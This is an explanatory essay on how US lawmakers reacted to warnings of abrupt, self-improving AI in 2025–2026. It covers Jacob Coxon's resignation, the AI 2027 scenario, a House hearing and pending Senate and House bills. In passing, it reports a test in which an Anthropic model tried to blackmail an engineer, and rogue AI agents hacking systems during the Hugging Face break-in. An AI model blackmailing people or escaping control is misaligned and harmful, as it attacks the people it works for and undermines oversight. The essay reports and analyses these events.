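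Three of the members most concerned about safety had technical training. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, is a physicist who programmed neural networks in the 1990s. Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, was studying for a master's in machine learning. They may worry because they understand the technology, or they may have studied it because it already interested them.

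The method has several weaknesses. The search found no substantial statement from 151 members, so their views are unknown. One model assigned the scores by reading another model's research, and the author calls them noisy. The author checked many of the quotations and found few errors, but published no systematic accuracy test. One commenter on the post also pointed out that politicians may not vote in line with what they say about a risk.

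Even so, the list helps show whether later events changed minds in Congress. The search used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which dates from 2025, so it probably took place before Anthropic announced Mythos and before the Hugging Face break-in. The list already included Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal, Ted Lieu and Mike Rounds, who all pressed for action on AI in the months after the break-in. The author published the code and the collected quotations, so anyone could repeat the search and look for members who were silent or dismissive before 2026 but no longer are. They would have to score the old and new statements together, with the same model, because otherwise a change in the scorer could be mistaken for a change of mind.

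## Warnings of self-improving AI, 2025 and 2026

By late 2025, only about 20 members of Congress had publicly taken AGI seriously. In the three days after 8 September 2026, dozens called for urgent action on AI in response to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and warned that it and OpenAI were racing to build AI that improves itself. His warning included a claim about abrupt progress, but other factors may also have influenced the response. Coxon was an insider who had given up shares, and his warning came seven weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in and eight weeks before an election.

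### How self-improvement could make progress abrupt

Researchers at AI companies write code, run experiments and decide what to try next. If AI systems learn to do this work better than people, they can build a better successor, which will do the work better still. Suppose that one step of progress takes human researchers a year, and that each step makes the next round of research twice as fast. The steps then take a year, six months, three months and so on:

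1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 years

Ten steps would take just under two years instead of ten, and the last five would take 22 days altogether. A government that noticed the acceleration only after the fifth step would have about three weeks to respond.

This conclusion depends on AI speeding up research faster than the research gets harder. If each step also needs twice as much work as the one before, the two effects cancel and every step takes a year. Experiments also need computing power, and a faster researcher still has to wait for chips. People can therefore accept that AI will soon do research and still doubt that progress will be abrupt.

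Many AI researchers take the possibility of self-improving AI seriously. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 of them, 11 of whom worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Seventeen feared that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it, and 18 thought that automating AI research would amplify all the other risks. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself this way. The sample is too small to show how common these views are in the field, but the interviews show why people who hold them are alarmed.

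### Experiments on sudden change

No published experiment appears to have varied only how suddenly AI advances in the text participants read. Such an experiment would need two texts with the same date and the same final level of AI, one describing steady progress and the other a sudden jump. An argument about the speed of change did comparatively well in the AI Impacts polls, but they compared it with arguments on other subjects, not with a version describing gradual change.

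The closest test concerns climate change. Some scientists and campaigners warn of tipping points, thresholds beyond which a small rise in temperature causes a large and possibly irreversible change. In *Tipping points ahead?*, Formanski, Pein and colleagues (2022) tested whether such warnings make people see climate change as riskier. In the summer of 2020, they randomly assigned 381 people, nearly all of them German, to four groups. One group read that unchanged emissions would bring abrupt changes once warming passed certain thresholds, and watched an animated graph of temperature rising faster and faster. Another read that the changes would be continuous and watched temperature rise in a straight line. A third read only general facts and a warning about the impacts, and the fourth read nothing. The table gives average answers on seven-point scales.

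| | Sudden change | Steady change | General facts | No text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86 | 87 | 99 | 109 |
| Likelihood of abrupt shifts in the climate | 5.57 | 4.81 | 4.49 | 4.79 |
| Overall risk of climate change | 5.67 | 5.64 | 5.62 | 5.62 |
| How catastrophic the harm would be | 2.84 | 2.72 | 2.73 | 2.71 |
| Control over the consequences | 1.94 | 1.93 | 2.10 | 1.99 |

Those who read about sudden change rated abrupt shifts as more likely by about three-quarters of a point, but they didn't rate climate change as riskier, more catastrophic or harder to control.

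Perceived overall risk differed by 0.03 points between the sudden and steady texts, with a margin of error of about 0.26. The sudden text could therefore have raised perceived risk by up to about 0.3 points, but a large effect is very unlikely. About two-thirds of participants were in their twenties. Participants were already worried, averaging 5.6 out of 7, so their ratings had less room to rise than those of a less worried sample.

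Formanski and colleagues suspect that their texts were too abstract. The texts named no ice sheet or forest that might reach a tipping point and did not estimate when one might. If they are right, a claim about abrupt change may need a date and an example to raise concern. The study did find one difference in behaviour. Participants could pledge part of a €50 voucher they might win to environmental organisations, and both groups that saw a graph pledged about €7 more than the group that read nothing. The shape of the graph made no difference to the amount pledged.

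The result may not carry over to AI, and only an experiment on AI could settle whether it does. People can picture adapting slowly to a warmer climate, so steady warming is a familiar danger, but steady progress in AI may sound harmless compared with a sudden jump.

### Why people underestimate rapid growth

People may also fail to picture what rapid growth would do. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* quotes a definition of exponential growth bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". People with this bias expect something that keeps doubling to rise by about the same amount each time. Psychologists have documented the bias since the 1970s, even among people with advanced training in mathematics.

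The error could be large for AI. By the lowest of Amodei's 2023 estimates, the computing effort behind the most powerful systems grew about 5.7-fold a year. Someone who saw the first year's increase and expected the same amount to be added every year would predict about 15-fold growth after three years, but the true figure would be about 180-fold.

Correcting the bias can change views on policy. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) describes three studies of Americans in March 2020. The researchers first asked people to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. On average, people underestimated the growth by 46%, guessing too high for the early days and too low for the last two. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

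In the second study, a random half of the participants read a short reminder that cases were doubling every three days. They gave better estimates and supported social distancing more than the other half. In the third, everyone learned the doubling time and predicted the number of cases 15 days later, but half of them first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart. Their final estimates were 173% higher, and they supported distancing and a lockdown more. The effects on support were statistically significant, but not by a wide margin (p = 0.019 and 0.024). The German study *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* also found that teaching people about the bias could increase their consent to such measures.

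Telling people that the bias exists does not seem to be enough. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than 80% of participants expected others to underestimate the number of cases, and then underestimated it themselves. Describing the growth by its doubling time reduced the error.

The virus studies and the climate study changed different beliefs, so their results need not conflict. Participants who understood the growth of the virus expected far more cases, and so more harm. The two climate texts described different paths of change but used the same words for the harm at the end. The abruptness claim about AI, that people will have little time to react, is partly about the path. A campaigner who explains the growth of computing power therefore also has to show what 180 times as much computing would let an AI system do.

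### *AI 2027* and a House hearing

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known recent claim of abrupt AI progress. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before. In the scenario, a fictional American company automates programming early in 2027 and then AI research. By autumn its AI systems do a year's thinking every week, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. In one ending the company keeps racing against China and AI kills everyone, and in the other the company slows down and people keep control.

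Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that May that he had read the scenario. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans could end up under Chinese AI. In February, at a summit in Paris, he had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Reading the scenario may not explain why he discussed loss of control in May, since he was answering a direct question then and giving a speech in February. Two months after the interview, the White House published its AI plan, titled *Winning the Race*.

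The claim that AI progress will be abrupt, like the claim that AGI will arrive early, can support racing as well as restraint. In the ten-step example, a rival that started six months after the leader would be finishing its second step when the leader finished its tenth. Anyone who expects this kind of progress has a strong reason to fear being second.

Both conclusions came up on 25 June 2025, when Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official who later addressed the April 2026 roundtable, spoke to a House committee on competition with China. He said the United States was in two races. One was with China for economic and military advantage. The other was a race to superintelligence, which he described as humanity against time, and which everyone could lose whoever got there first. He asked for better protection and faster adoption of American technology, but also for a narrow dialogue with China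 about superintelligence.

According to the blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development, and asked which line China must not cross. Beall answered that the line was automated research. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, added that nobody would want an AI capable of blackmail to design its successor.

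Most of the hearing was about beating China. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. The plainest expression of worry came in response to a test result rather than a forecast, when Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's model had tried to blackmail an engineer. After Clark reassured him, Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better".

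There is little sign that Beall changed anyone's mind. Moran brought up automated research before Beall did, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, was already working on a bill to require that AGI be aligned with human values. But Moran stayed interested, and by September 2026 he and Ted Lieu were sponsoring the bill to require a kill switch.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) also quotes his prediction that AI systems would soon be able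 to "revolutionize any field overnight". He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts made claims about abruptness, speed, capability and extinction.

The Associated Press reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By the next evening the main post had over 115 million views (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). One person can view a post several times, so the audience was probably smaller, but it was still far larger than that of any experiment or briefing on AI risk.

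Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines about it. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, but did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

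Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed the next day. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His estimate is a personal judgment that outsiders can't check. His statement that Anthropic lacked a plan is better evidence, because he runs that work and had no obvious reason to understate its progress. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years.

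Coxon's record gave sceptics some reason to doubt him. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, though he feared that it would have to cut corners later. By leaving, he gave up Anthropic shares that he would have received two months later, but he still owned shares in OpenAI. On 10 September the conservative site Townhall published *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026), with a headline describing the story as "a lot more complicated". Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt".

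The shares help show whether he is sincere, but not whether he is right. If he had wanted money, he could have waited two months. His remaining stake in OpenAI gives him little reason to accuse the company of gambling with people's lives.

### Congress in September

Members of Congress reacted within a day. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported on 11 September that Democrats led the response, joined by a handful of Republicans. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Bernie Sanders said that he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Moran agreed that Congress had to act, but wrote that "we need AI to flourish". Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that the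 response was broader than after earlier warnings by staff at the two companies, and included lawmakers who rarely spoke forcefully about AI.

A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and said that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. The same member still supported a select committee, because it would save other members' staff from having to learn about AI. Lawmakers may therefore support a measure for reasons other than concern about the danger.

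OpenAI also asked for rules that week. LaCasse reported that on 9 September its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements, and for global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". According to Reuters, the company was concerned that AI could accelerate its own development, which is the abruptness claim. National rules would also bind OpenAI's American rivals, so the company had a commercial interest in them too. Anthropic had recently said that it would put safety before speed when the two conflicted.

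The most promising bill was in the Senate, where Amy Klobuchar was negotiating with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it the following week. People close to the talks credited Coxon's resignation, but according to Reuters, Thune was already describing the bill as long in the making by late July, so the resignation can at most have sped it up. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiators were divided over how far to go and that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was publicly raising concerns.

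The outlines of the proposal came out over the next few days:

- Companies would be responsible for designing safe products, and federal courts would have a role in enforcement (Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*).
- The commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, known as a duty of care (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)).
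- The government could block unsafe models, but the law would override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

In the second week, on 14 September, President Trump wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He also said he was a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). The title of Basu (2026), *I am the Hoax Buster*, suggests that the dispute had become personal. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said Congress should "not smother American innovation". The House had only four working days left before the election.

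Hawley and Blumenthal meanwhile pressed for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to evaluate AI systems. Solender (2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*) obtained their letter, in which they relied on the summer's hacking, not on Coxon, and argued that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI could do.

On 16 September Sanders held a private briefing for senators of both parties. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) had reported that it would cover the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) listed the planned speakers as the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton; Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the break-in; and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Senators could thus hear both an expert's warning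 and an account of a real incident. Tegmark said afterwards that concern was finally breaking through in Washington (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). Tegmark campaigns for regulation, so his impression is weak evidence that senators had changed their minds.

Klobuchar was still promoting her proposal on 19 September, when KFGO's *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (2026) described duties to assess, report and reduce serious risks. Ten days later the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that there was no bipartisan agreement, the committee could not take up the bill before the election, and he was frustrated. The surge of interest lasted about three weeks and produced no vote.

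### What caused the response

The evidence of influence is weakest for the abruptness claim. Coxon and OpenAI made it, but none of the lawmakers quoted in Solender's two reports mentioned AI improving itself. They spoke of extinction, urgency and agents that had already hacked other systems. *AI 2027* had described self-improvement in far more detail 17 months earlier and drawn much less response from Congress. Some members may have found the idea persuasive without repeating it, because "AI could kill us all" is easier to put in a statement than an argument about research speed.

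Coxon's sacrifice probably made him more credible to people who distrust AI executives, as most Americans do. But he was not the first insider to take such a risk. In 2024 Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, though he expected to lose his shares. Other prominent employees of both companies had also resigned over safety. More unusually, in 2026 a serving head of safety research immediately agreed with Coxon in public. Sanders pointed to this kind of evidence when he said that "the very people building this technology" admitted the danger.

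The break-in better explains why this warning did more than earlier ones. Earlier insiders had warned that systems might escape control, but Coxon could point to actual cases, and he told Mills that the recent incidents made the danger evident. Hawley and Blumenthal gave the same reason for acting. However, the break-in had been public since July and had led to a modest number of letters and investigations, not calls for action from dozens of members. The most likely explanation is that the incidents made the warning believable and that the resignation, seen by tens of millions of people, forced members to respond.

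The election could have encouraged members of Congress to speak about AI and also kept them from passing laws on it. Bill Foster, the physicist in the House, said AI was among the top issues voters raised with him, so candidates had a reason to speak. But the House was about to leave for six weeks, and many Democrats talked about AI as work for 2027, when they hoped to hold a majority. The election was almost as near in late August, so it can't explain why so many members spoke up on 9 and 10 September.

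Researchers can't rerun that week in Congress, but they could test the first three explanations on the public. They would write a warning in eight versions, each with or without the claim about self-improvement, the writer's lost shares and the account of the break-in. With 1,600 participants, 800 would see each element and 800 would not, and the study could reliably detect an effect of

2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 800) = 0.07

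or 7 percentage points for each. It could also show whether the break-in makes the abruptness claim more persuasive, though only if that difference were much larger.

### The bills in December

Three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI were pending in Congress by early December. Transformer (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Unlike the September Senate draft, none would override stronger state laws.

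The proposals differ in how much they would require. Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. California Democrat Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm their models cause to others without instructions to do so.

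The SAFE AI Act also comes closest to addressing the abruptness claim, because it would let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If the ten steps of self-improvement in the earlier example began the day it became law, AI would have completed two steps by the time those measures started and would complete the other eight within the next six months.
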